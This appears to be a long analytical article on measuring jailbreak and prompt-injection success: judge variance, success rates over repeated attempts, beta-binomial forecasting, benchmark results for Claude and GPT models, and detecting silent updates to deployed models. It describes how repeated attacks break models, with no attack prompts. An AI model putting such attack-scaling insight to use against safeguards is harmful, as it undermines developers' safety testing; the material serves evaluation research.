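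The choice of prompts also mattered more than the temperature. On a separate set of calibration prompts, Gemma failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. On the main set, it failed 19.5% of the time at temperature 0. A higher temperature does not always mean more failures. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, and in Larsen's experiment full compliance was least common at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that responses at high temperature may be too incoherent to help with the request.

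### Ten verdicts on one response

In May 2026, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit of the chip company Qualcomm proposed a metric called Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a jailbreak as successful only if all k verdicts are "harmful". They applied it to four published attack methods and five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The verdicts came from two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.

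Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The most successful attack fell from 96% to 80%. When the judge ran at temperature 0, the ASR did not fall, because the later verdicts always matched the first. The whole drop therefore came from noise in the judge, and it does not show how often the target model would fail if sent the same prompt again.

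Monteuuis and colleagues describe single-verdict rates as inflated and recommend requiring several harmful verdicts. But requiring unanimity biases rates downward. If a judge recognises a particular harmful response 95% of the time, ten independent verdicts will be unanimous only 60% of the time. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered one attack's ten-verdict rate from 86% to 32%. A majority vote would reduce the noise while treating false positives and false negatives alike. Running the judge at temperature 0 makes its verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct.

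The size of the test is unclear because the paper gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. If there were only 10, a single prompt could change a rate by ten percentage points. The paper also doesn't correct its confidence intervals for repeated attacks on the same prompt.

A side experiment did repeat the responses, sending each of 20 harmless prompts ten times at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5's texts matched exactly 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%. These figures set only an upper limit on how often the verdict could change between runs.

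### A change of procedure that reverses a ranking

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests throughout. On the model Vicuna, an attack called rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and one called DeepInception on 32%. The original procedure allowed up to 25 responses per request for the rewriting attack and one for DeepInception. When the limit was five for both, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% of requests and DeepInception on 66%.

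With 50 requests, the 95% interval around each of these rates extends 10 to 13 points on either side, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to which requests happened to be on the list. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim statistical significance. The reversal occurred mainly because the new limits changed how many attempts each attack had at a request, and so changed the quantity being estimated. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of responses.

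Another of their experiments gives direct evidence that responses to the same prompt vary by chance. Llama 2 received each of the 50 requests 100 times, in the original wording, at a temperature of 0.8. After one response to each request, none of the three judges had counted any successes. Over 100 responses, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to a search for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a model judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the share at about 42%.

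Judge errors accumulate over so many responses. A false-positive rate of just 0.7% per response would make half the requests appear to succeed at least once in 100 runs. The manual reading mostly agreed with the model judge, which suggests that many of the successes the judge counted were real, although the reader had no fixed criteria. The phrase search clearly counted too many responses as successes, since some of them were incoherent. An attack that used less common languages had the highest success rate of the eight under the phrase search, at 96%, but the lowest under the model judge, at 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of that attack's 50 selected responses had just translated the request back into English.

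### Crossed random effects

A crossed design varies several factors at once so that an analyst can estimate how much each contributes to differences in the ratings. Every rater assesses responses to many prompts, and many raters assess the responses to each prompt. The analyst can therefore distinguish a harsh rater from a dangerous prompt, which would be impossible if each rater saw a separate set of prompts.

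Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, used such a design for models that accept images as well as text. Red teamers, people who test a system by attacking it, wrote 726 prompts and sent each one once to four models. Seventeen annotators then rated the 2,904 responses, with about 16 ratings per response. The statistical model has the form

log[p/(1 − p)] = β + uᵢ + vⱼ,

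where p is the probability that annotator j rates a response to prompt i as harmful. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that rating. The term β covers fixed effects, such as which AI model responded and what strategy the prompt used. The random effects uᵢ and vⱼ are the prompt's and the annotator's own departures from it. The analysis assumes that each set of departures follows a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates the two standard deviations.

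The standard deviation was 1.92 for prompts and 0.66 for participants. According to the paper's main text, these participants were the annotators, so the 0.66 reflects differences in how strictly they rated, not in how skilfully the red teamers wrote.

These figures can be converted into probabilities. If a typical prompt has a 10% chance of a harmful rating, its log-odds are ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. Adding 1.92 gives −0.28, or 43%, and subtracting 1.92 gives −4.12, or about 2%. About two thirds of prompts would fall between 2% and 43%. The same calculation for annotators gives a range from 5% to 18%.

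The spread is lopsided, so the average failure rate is higher than the typical prompt's rate. With a standard deviation of 1.92, the average would be about 20%, and about one prompt in eight would fail more than half the time. A published rate of 20% would then be twice the typical prompt's rate and less than half the rate for the worst eighth.

Each model answered each prompt only once, so these figures do not separate differences between prompts from chance variation within a prompt. If a model gave an unusually harmful response by chance, all 16 or so ratings of that response would probably be high. The statistical model has no term for the individual response, so it may attribute some of this chance variation to the prompt. But the 1.92 also leaves out differences explained by the fixed effects, such as those between attack strategies, so the full spread between prompts could be larger.

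### How much variation the judge adds

Random effects divide the variance of a score into components, which show what an evaluator would gain from more prompts, more runs or more judges. Suppose J judges score R responses to each of P prompts. If the effects simply add up, the variance of the average score is

σₚ²/P + σᵣ²/(PR) + σⱼ²/J,

where the three components are the variances between prompts, between runs of the same prompt, and between judges. Extra runs shrink only the middle term. Extra prompts shrink the first two, but no number of prompts or runs reduces the last.

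*CyclicJudge* (2026) found that on MT-Bench, a general benchmark of answer quality, differences between prompts were the largest source of variance in individual scores. But with one run per prompt and one judge, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark's average, because averaging over prompts had reduced the variance from other sources. The variance between runs was lower for more capable models, so the flip rates Larsen found in small models may overstate the instability of stronger ones.

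Model judges can also account for most of the variance in safety scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a variance analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12 hazard categories. Terms involving the judge made up 73% of the variance, and differences between items in the same category made up 20.8%. The judge-related share ranged from 68% to 83% when the researchers dropped one judge at a time. Each item was a prompt with one saved response, so the analysis could not measure how much responses to the same prompt vary between runs. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that swapping one benchmark's scoring method for another's changed the unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did.

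Van Doren and Ford found that prompts varied far more than raters, which seems to conflict with this result. The difference may arise because their raters were people who shared one written scale and agreed closely, while model judges can apply quite different thresholds.

Measured failure rates can change even when the judge model stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes an experiment that kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and changed only its instructions. Across 400 harmful requests and six target models, the share of a model's responses judged harmful changed by up to 24.2 percentage points. Superficial rewording of the same instructions changed it by up to 20.1 points. By category, the effect ranged from zero for harassment to 39.6 points for copyright. Copyright was also Larsen's least stable category, so some of the apparent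 inconsistency there may come from an unclear definition of failure.

### Rewording the prompt

People can phrase the same request in many ways, and each wording may have its own failure probability. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested this on seven open models with 520 harmful requests, including or removing fixed parts of the prompt. Under one attack, the attack success rate was 22% for Llama 2 and 1.5% for Llama 3 with a general safety instruction, and 31% and 6.5% without it. The instruction did not always help, as one model's rate was 96% with it and 93% without it. Removing a different fixed sentence lowered another model's rate from 85% to zero.

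The results list the same Llama 2 configuration, with the safety instruction on, three times, at 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2%. These repeats give a rough check on how much the rate varies by chance. Their two-point spread is small compared with the instruction's nine-point effect.

Machado and colleagues compared configurations with the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of responses as independent, although both came from the same 520 requests. Ignoring this pairing usually makes the test less sensitive, so the significant differences are probably real. But because the test compares whole distributions of scores, it cannot show whether an individual request's score changed because of the wording or by chance.

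Separating those two requires several wordings of each request and several runs of each wording. An analyst could then estimate separate variances between requests, between wordings of the same request, and between runs of the same wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) covers requests and wordings, with five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts, but for the opposite kind of error, the refusal of harmless requests. Each rewording must also keep the original intent, and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a separate check for this. In that study, all the models also received identical text, prepared in advance, so that differences between models could not come from differences in wording.

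Such care is rare in research on jailbreaks. Machado and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on the safety of language models and found that only four used any statistical methods to examine their results. Two of those used statistics for other purposes, such as measuring agreement between annotators, so only two papers (5%) tested the attack success rate itself. In the other papers, a nine-point difference between two attacks could be no larger than the effect of one safety instruction on Llama 2.

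## What success over repeated attempts reveals about variation

Published jailbreak results often omit how many times each prompt failed, so outsiders cannot group the attempts and run a dispersion test. Many give the attack success rate for several different numbers of attempts, and two such figures are enough for an indirect test. This rate, written ASR@k, is the share of harmful goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises with k, but more slowly when some goals are much harder to achieve than others.

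### The gap below the constant-probability curve

If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, all k attempts at a goal come to nothing with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each goal has its own success probability P, with average π, and attempts at the same goal are still independent, the share of goals still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − P)ᵏ. For k of 2 or more, the graph of this function bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average over unequal values of P is higher than its value at the average, (1 − π)ᵏ. Differences between goals therefore always make ASR@k lower than the constant-probability curve that starts from the same one-attempt rate.

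At k = 2, the gap equals τ², the variance of P between goals, which also appears in the dispersion tests. This is because the average of (1 − P)² is (1 − π)² + τ², so ASR@2 is τ² lower than 1 − (1 − π)². Dividing the gap by π(1 − π) gives the intraclass correlation ρ.

More attempts make the gap easier to see. If half the goals have a 4% chance of success per attempt and half have 16%, ASR@2 is 18.6%, compared with 19.0% if every goal has a 10% chance. At 50 attempts, the figures are 93.5% and 99.5%.

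The test is indirect because a shortfall can have other causes. If one refusal makes the next more likely, ASR@k will also fall below the curve. An attacker who learns between attempts can raise ASR@k and hide real differences between goals.

### Why the hardest goals set the pace

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the curve for the beta-binomial model, in which the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution with shape parameters α and β. Averaging (1 − P)ᵏ over that distribution gives the unbroken share as a product:

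1 − ASR@k = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt also comes to nothing, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors creep towards 1, because a goal that has withstood many attempts is probably a hard one. For large k the product is close to

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

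This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken goals by the same factor, 10^(−α). If α is 0.5, about 32% of the unbroken goals remain unbroken after each tenfold increase. Under a constant probability, the decline is exponential and soon becomes much faster. At 1% per attempt, 37% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

The exponent depends only on α, which describes how many goals have a success probability close to zero. After 1,000 attempts, a goal with a 1% chance per attempt has almost certainly been achieved at least once, while one with a 0.01% chance remains unachieved about 90% of the time. After k attempts, nearly all the remaining goals therefore have probabilities around 1/k or lower. Near zero, the height of the beta curve is proportional to P^(α − 1), so the share of goals with probabilities below 1/k is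 proportional to k^(−α). The easier goals affect only the constant that multiplies k^(−α).

A smaller α puts more goals near zero and slows the growth of ASR@k. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that an attacker then needs more attempts, although they state the reverse in a remark.

### Three figures for Claude Opus 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic published results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark includes jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. The Decoder's article *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100.

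The table compares these rates with three models. The constant-probability model uses only the one-attempt rate. The other two models each have two parameters, fitted to the rates at one and 100 attempts, so the rate at ten attempts tests their predictions.

| Attempts | Reported | Constant probability | Beta distribution | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
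| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | – | 100% | 84% | 63% |

A constant probability is clearly wrong, since it predicts that almost every goal will be achieved at least once within 100 attempts. The matching beta distribution has α of about 0.37 and β of about 7.4. It predicts a 27.5% success rate within ten attempts, six points below the observed rate, so its shape is doubtful too. If the benchmark has only a few dozen scenarios, a gap of that size could be due to which scenarios happened to be selected.

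The last column shows a crude model in which no attempt ever succeeds in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. Its rate at ten attempts is within half a percentage point of the reported one. Feng and colleagues describe a similar extension of their model, with a separate share of goals that no attempt can break. Without that share, a beta model implies that every goal will eventually be broken.

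The good fit does not prove that 37% of the scenarios are unbreakable, because scenarios with a 0.01% chance of being broken per attempt would produce nearly the same three figures. The two models' predictions differ by 21 percentage points at 1,000 attempts, so results for up to 100 attempts are of little use in predicting how often a more persistent attacker would succeed.

### Different attacks instead of repeats

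The formulas are simplest when each attempt sends the same prompt. Gray Swan's benchmark instead uses attacks that expert red teamers devised in a competition, and the firm selected those that worked on several models. Its "100 attempts" therefore appear to be different attacks, not 100 responses to one prompt. Because of this selection, the 4.7% success rate is for unusually effective attacks.

If the evaluator draws attacks at random from the pool, P becomes a scenario's average success rate over all the attacks. The curve can then show differences between scenarios, but not whether a 5% rate means that every attack succeeds 5% of the time or that a twentieth of the attacks always succeed. Drawing without replacement makes the curve rise slightly faster. If exactly one of 40 attacks always works, 15 draws include it 37.5% of the time without replacement and 31.6% of the time with replacement.

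Anthropic had retired this benchmark by the time of Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, because its models scored too close to the maximum for useful comparison. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again taken from a competition and selected because they worked across models. Because the benchmark changed, the drop in the one-attempt rate from 4.7% to 0.2% does not measure progress between the two models. The rates within the new benchmark can still be compared with those a constant probability would produce. The ranges in the table allow for rounding in the one-attempt rate.

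| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Constant probability predicts at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.2–3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 6.5–7.9% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37–38% |

All three models' figures fall below the prediction, and the gap for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol is far too large to come from rounding. The gap for Opus 5 could be as small as a fifth of a percentage point, but its successes could still all come from one scenario. If the 28 scenarios have equal weight, a single vulnerable scenario with a 5.6% success rate would produce an overall rate of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.1% at 15.

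Rounding affects extrapolation more. Beta curves that agree with Opus 5's two published figures give values from about 7% to 27% at 1,000 attempts. Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on this benchmark.

### Counting the scenarios that fell

Anthropic's other tests of Opus 5 allow a more direct check because the company published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and the browser test used attacks by professional red teamers. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. The last column gives the number of scenarios expected to have at least one success if all attempts in a test had the same chance of succeeding.

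| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios that fell | Expected to fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 27 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 9 |
| Browser use | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 41 |

In the computer-use test, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had fallen at random among the attempts, the chance of this would be less than one in 10¹⁶. The success rate was 7.5% in that scenario, while the other 13 had no successes in 2,600 attempts. Some of the clustering may come from an attacker that builds on what has already worked, but the overall rate of 0.54% doesn't describe any of the scenarios well.

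The success rate per attempt can also fall while the share of scenarios with at least one success rises. When Anthropic added a safeguard that checks the material an agent receives from its tools, the share of coding attacks on Claude Mythos 5 that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11 of 40. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

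### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

With the number of successes on each goal, an evaluator can estimate α much better than from two or three points on a curve. Feng and colleagues built a forecasting method, SABER, on this idea. It has three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each goal and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most probable under the beta-binomial model.
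3. Start from the observed ASR@n and extend it to a larger number of attempts, N, with the power law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

For example, if attacks have succeeded on 65% of goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.16, the unbroken share at 1,000 attempts would be 35% multiplied by 10^(−0.16), or 0.69. That leaves about 24% of goals unbroken, for an ASR@1000 of 76%. Starting from the observed rate makes the forecast less dependent on β and corrects for some of the model's error at n attempts.

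To test SABER, the researchers combined three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful goals, which gave them an accurate ASR@1000. They then predicted the ASR@1000 from only 100 of those attempts per goal, drawn at random. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

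The baseline method was off by 12.04 points. It puts each goal's observed success rate into the constant-probability formula and averages the results. But this gives a goal with no successes in 100 attempts a probability of zero, however many attempts follow. A goal with a 0.1% chance per attempt will show no successes in 100 attempts about 90% of the time, yet it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000. In the worst case, the baseline predicted 65% when the true rate was 88%, while SABER predicted 89%.

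SABER's largest error was six points. Nine of its 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety test. Three of the combinations were easy to predict because attacks had succeeded on more than 99% of goals by 1,000 attempts.

The same method can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In three examples based on 200 attempts per goal, it predicted that attackers would succeed on 95% of goals after about 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

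The beta distribution passed the researchers' tests of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the p-values were borderline or too many goals had success rates near zero or one. SABER's forecasts were still fairly accurate in those cases, which suggests that a tenfold extrapolation does not need exactly the right distribution. The choice of distribution would matter far more in an extrapolation to a million attempts, because a small group of unbreakable goals would eventually stop the ASR from rising.

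Feng and colleagues warn that α and β depend on the set of goals and the combination of attack, target model and judge, and are "not universal constants". In their results, α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 across 12 combinations tested on the same goals. For one attack on Llama, changing only the judge changed α from 0.81 to 0.54. A tenfold increase in attempts would leave 15% of the unbroken goals still unbroken with the first value and 29% with the second.

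The published accuracy was also measured under favourable conditions. The 100 attempts used for each forecast came from the same 10,000 used to calculate the true answer, so the system, the goals and the attack could not change between them. When the researchers used only 40 of the 159 goals to make the forecasts, the average error rose to 2.9 points, still much better than the baseline. They did not test the method on new kinds of goals or on the most expensive models.

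### The same one-attempt rate with different prospects

An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft shows how much the one-attempt rate can leave out. They repeated an earlier study of Llama 2 chat models, using 100 harmful prompts and 49 combinations of the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens. The earlier study had concluded that some settings made the models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each prompt under every setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They later added two higher temperatures.

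For the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 in almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. The ASR@49 rose markedly as the settings became more random. If every attempt had a constant 0.2 probability of success, the ASR@49 would have been nearly 100% in every setting, because the chance of 49 straight failures is 0.8⁴⁹, or about 0.00002.

The success rates of individual prompts explain this. With little randomness, most prompts worked either almost always or almost never. More randomness lowered the success rate of many prompts but raised others slightly above zero, which left the average roughly unchanged. In a simplified example with 100 prompts, if 20 always succeed and 80 never do, both the one-attempt ASR and the ASR@49 are 20%. If 15 always succeed, 50 succeed 10% of the time and 35 never do, the one-attempt ASR is still 20%, but the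 ASR@49 is about 65%.

The one-attempt rate estimates the average of P, which is the chance that a single try at a randomly chosen goal succeeds. ASR@k estimates the average of 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ, which is the chance that at least one of k tries at the same randomly chosen goal succeeds. One attempt per goal is not enough to determine the second average, because it cannot measure how much P varies between goals.

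Feng and colleagues show that the constant-probability formula is correct when an attacker picks a new random goal for every attempt, even if the goals differ. Under the beta distribution fitted to Opus 4.5, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen scenario would have a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with 99% if each attempt used an independently chosen scenario.

Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM had a fitted average one-attempt success rate of about 27%, compared with about 15% for one called Text Augmentation. By 15 attempts Text Augmentation was ahead, and at 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM's α was only 0.16, while Text Augmentation's was 0.37, so ADV-LLM had a success rate near zero on many more goals.

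Repetition alone can therefore make a weak attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a published comparison of jailbreak methods and sent them, without any jailbreak, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. With 50 responses per prompt at a temperature of 2.0, the ASR@50 was 0.83. In the published comparison, which allowed about as many attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 0.88 on this model and many others scored below 0.6.

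The two studies used different judges, so the closeness of 0.83 and 0.88 is only suggestive. Some of the 160 prompts were also harmless, and a judge's false positives accumulate over 50 responses. Such errors would also inflate a jailbreak's ASR@50, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a new method's success over k attempts also show that it beats k repetitions of the original prompt.

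## Monitoring deployed models over time

Repeating prompts over a few days can show how much failure rates differ between prompts, but not whether those rates will hold next month. Finding that out requires continuing to send the same prompts to a deployed system, which its developer can alter without notice.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

Public interest in this question grew after Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites the comparison's best-known result, that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

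The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had asked only about primes. On that test, GPT-4 had switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", which looked like a collapse in ability. The 84% and 51% scores come from a revised test that also included composite numbers. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an evenly mixed list, so the drop may be due more to a change in GPT-4's default answer than to a loss of skill.

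Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) add in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the two versions were openly different. The study therefore showed that a product name can cover several systems, but it did not show that a fixed system drifts. The study did check for chance variation. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

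### One physics question, 6,930 times

Developers now offer dated model snapshots that are supposed to stay the same. Tschisgale and Wulff tested the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o by asking it the same multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs, taken from the German Physics Olympiad, ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They collected 6,930 answers at temperature 1. Each answer earned a quarter of a point for every option it correctly chose or left out. The scores averaged 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260, and showed no significant upward or downward trend.

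The researchers then averaged each set of ten scores and used a spectral test to look for cycles. Six cycles passed their significance threshold, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. The paper reports that these cycles explain 20.3% of the variance and move the score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough. It suggests that providers may use methods that need less computation when their servers are busy, which would lower quality in a daily and weekly rhythm.

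### How much noise alone would explain

The paper's figures cast doubt on the 20.3%. It is the sum of the six peaks' published powers, 0.00139, divided by the variance of the averaged scores, so that variance must have been about 0.0069. But averaging ten independent scores with a standard deviation of 0.26 produces a variance of 0.26²/10, or about 0.0068, even if the model never changes. The two variances are nearly equal, so the dispersion is almost exactly normal in Lexis's terms.

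That leaves about 1–3% of the variance for real change over time, although the true share could be as high as about 15% given sampling error. If cycles had explained 20% of the variance, the variance of the averages should have been about 0.0082, nearly three standard errors above the observed value.

The published amplitudes also imply a smaller share. A wave of amplitude A has a variance of A²/2. The six amplitudes range from 0.0144 to 0.0165, and half the sum of their squares is about 0.0007, or 10% of the total. The paper's figure is twice as large because it adds the squares without halving them. (In one common setting, the software halves the powers itself. If the researchers used that setting, the 20.3% follows correctly from their formula and the published amplitudes are too small.)

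Pure noise would give much the same result. The method averages the spectra of six overlapping stretches of the record, which yields 87 frequencies. By the paper's formula, each frequency would account for an average of 1.7% of the variance in pure noise. (The 87 shares add up to about 150% because the method spreads each wave over neighbouring frequencies.) A frequency is significant at the 5% level if its share reaches about 3.0%, and those that reach it by chance average about 3.5%. Six such frequencies would therefore appear to explain about 21% of the variance, or about 10% with the halving.

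Noise alone would also produce six or more such peaks roughly one time in four. The researchers set the threshold by shuffling the time points 1,000 times, which is a sound method for a single frequency, but they did not correct for testing 87. Noise would push about four of those over the threshold on average. The tallest peak was about 2.3 times the average noise level, and noise would produce at least one that tall nearly half the time.

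### The missing 24-hour peak

The spectrum has no significant peak at 24 hours, although that should be the clearest cycle if busy servers lower quality. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by supposing that the daily rhythm changes over the week. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one produces two side peaks, at 28.0 and 21.0 hours. They interpret the observed peaks at 30.9 and 21.0 hours as this pair.

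However, a daily rhythm that merely weakened at weekends would still leave a strong 24-hour peak. Even if it ran from Monday to Friday and stopped at the weekend, the 24-hour peak would have about eight times the power of either side peak. The 24-hour peak would vanish only if the weekday and weekend patterns cancelled out, which server load is unlikely to cause. If all weekdays shared one pattern and both weekend days shared another, the best hours on weekdays would have to be the worst at weekends, and the weekend swing would have to be two and a half times the weekday swing.

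The 9.6-hour peak doesn't fit the explanation either. The paper places side peaks of a 12-hour cycle at 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but its formula gives 12.9 and 11.2 hours.

The best evidence for the researchers' view is that the peaks at 7.3 days and 21.0 hours are close to two of the four periods their theory emphasises. Noise would produce peaks near at least two of the four about 1% to 7% of the time, depending on how close a peak must be to count. A new series of measurements, tested only at those four periods, could show whether the match was luck.

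The lack of a significant 24-hour peak is evidence against a large daily cycle, because a steady daily wave that moved the score by 0.02 either side of its average would have produced such a peak about 85% of the time. A small cycle remains possible. Even a confirmed cycle would concern accuracy on one physics question and would not show that refusals or jailbreaks follow the same rhythm.

### Shorter and sparser tests

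In a smaller experiment, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026, *Agents of Discovery*) had teams of GPT-4.1 agents analyse simulated particle collisions on five days, including a weekend. The quality of the analyses stayed fairly stable, though responses came faster at the weekend, presumably because the servers were less busy. With 16 runs per configuration, the experiment could have detected only large changes. On the worst day, 5 of 16 runs did not finish properly, which gives a 95% interval of 14% to 56% for the failure rate.

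Cummins-Mburu and colleagues gave current models about 105 everyday tasks each day from August 17 to 31, 2026. The three best models often swapped places. Closely matched models would do this by chance on a test of this size, because one more correct answer raises a score by almost a percentage point, but the researchers treat the swaps as meaningful variation. In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores seemed to worsen within days, and OpenAI announced on July 29 that it had changed the model.

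Repeating the test on the same day gives a baseline for chance variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this in the weeks before the US midterm elections. For every model, ratings of the same presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on one day. After 25 days, most models' ratings were still closer to the same model's earlier ratings than to other models' ratings on the same day.

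Two studies found changes in supposedly fixed snapshots:

- *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) retested Claude Sonnet 4.6 after seven weeks. The effect of the order of the answer options had roughly halved, while another measure of bias was the same to three decimal places. The model had also begun to refuse two questions on veterinary topics.
- *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the same GPT-4o snapshot as the physics study to evaluate other models' work. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper considers a silent update the only plausible explanation. Chance cannot account for the gap, but an exact zero every time could also come from a fault in the surrounding software.

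The GPT-4o snapshot was acting as a judge, so such a change could also shift other systems' measured failure rates.

### Detecting a change from outside

Most companies and researchers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. They cannot inspect the model, so they infer changes from its outputs. Rerunning a benchmark is expensive and can miss small changes. Chauvin and colleagues instead use log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these on request for the most likely tokens. Even a small change to a model usually shifts many log probabilities, including those for prompts unrelated to the change.

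Their monitoring has four steps:

1. Every hour, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities.
2. Average each token's log probability over 24 consecutive samples, and again over the next 24.
3. Calculate S, the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Report a suspected change if S is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent mean.

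A difference of 1.0 in a log probability means the probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. The averaging is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a model from a particular provider, for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public. Two of the providers they contacted replied but would not discuss details, although one said it makes changes regularly.

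Without the providers' records, nobody can tell how many of the 37 flagged changes were real or how many other changes the rule missed. The strict thresholds should keep false alarms rare, but they make live monitoring less sensitive than the laboratory version of the test, which could often detect a single step of extra training.

The monitored endpoints included the GPT-4o snapshot from the physics study. The monitoring detected no change in it between June and December 2025, which covers the whole physics experiment. This is evidence against a large, lasting change, but not against a daily cycle, which averaging over 24 hours would cancel out.

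*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of a model's replies. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities. The test looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied at temperature zero, so that the reply varies between them. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, after which the model returns the same token every time. The researchers sent up to five such prompts, three times each, to 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

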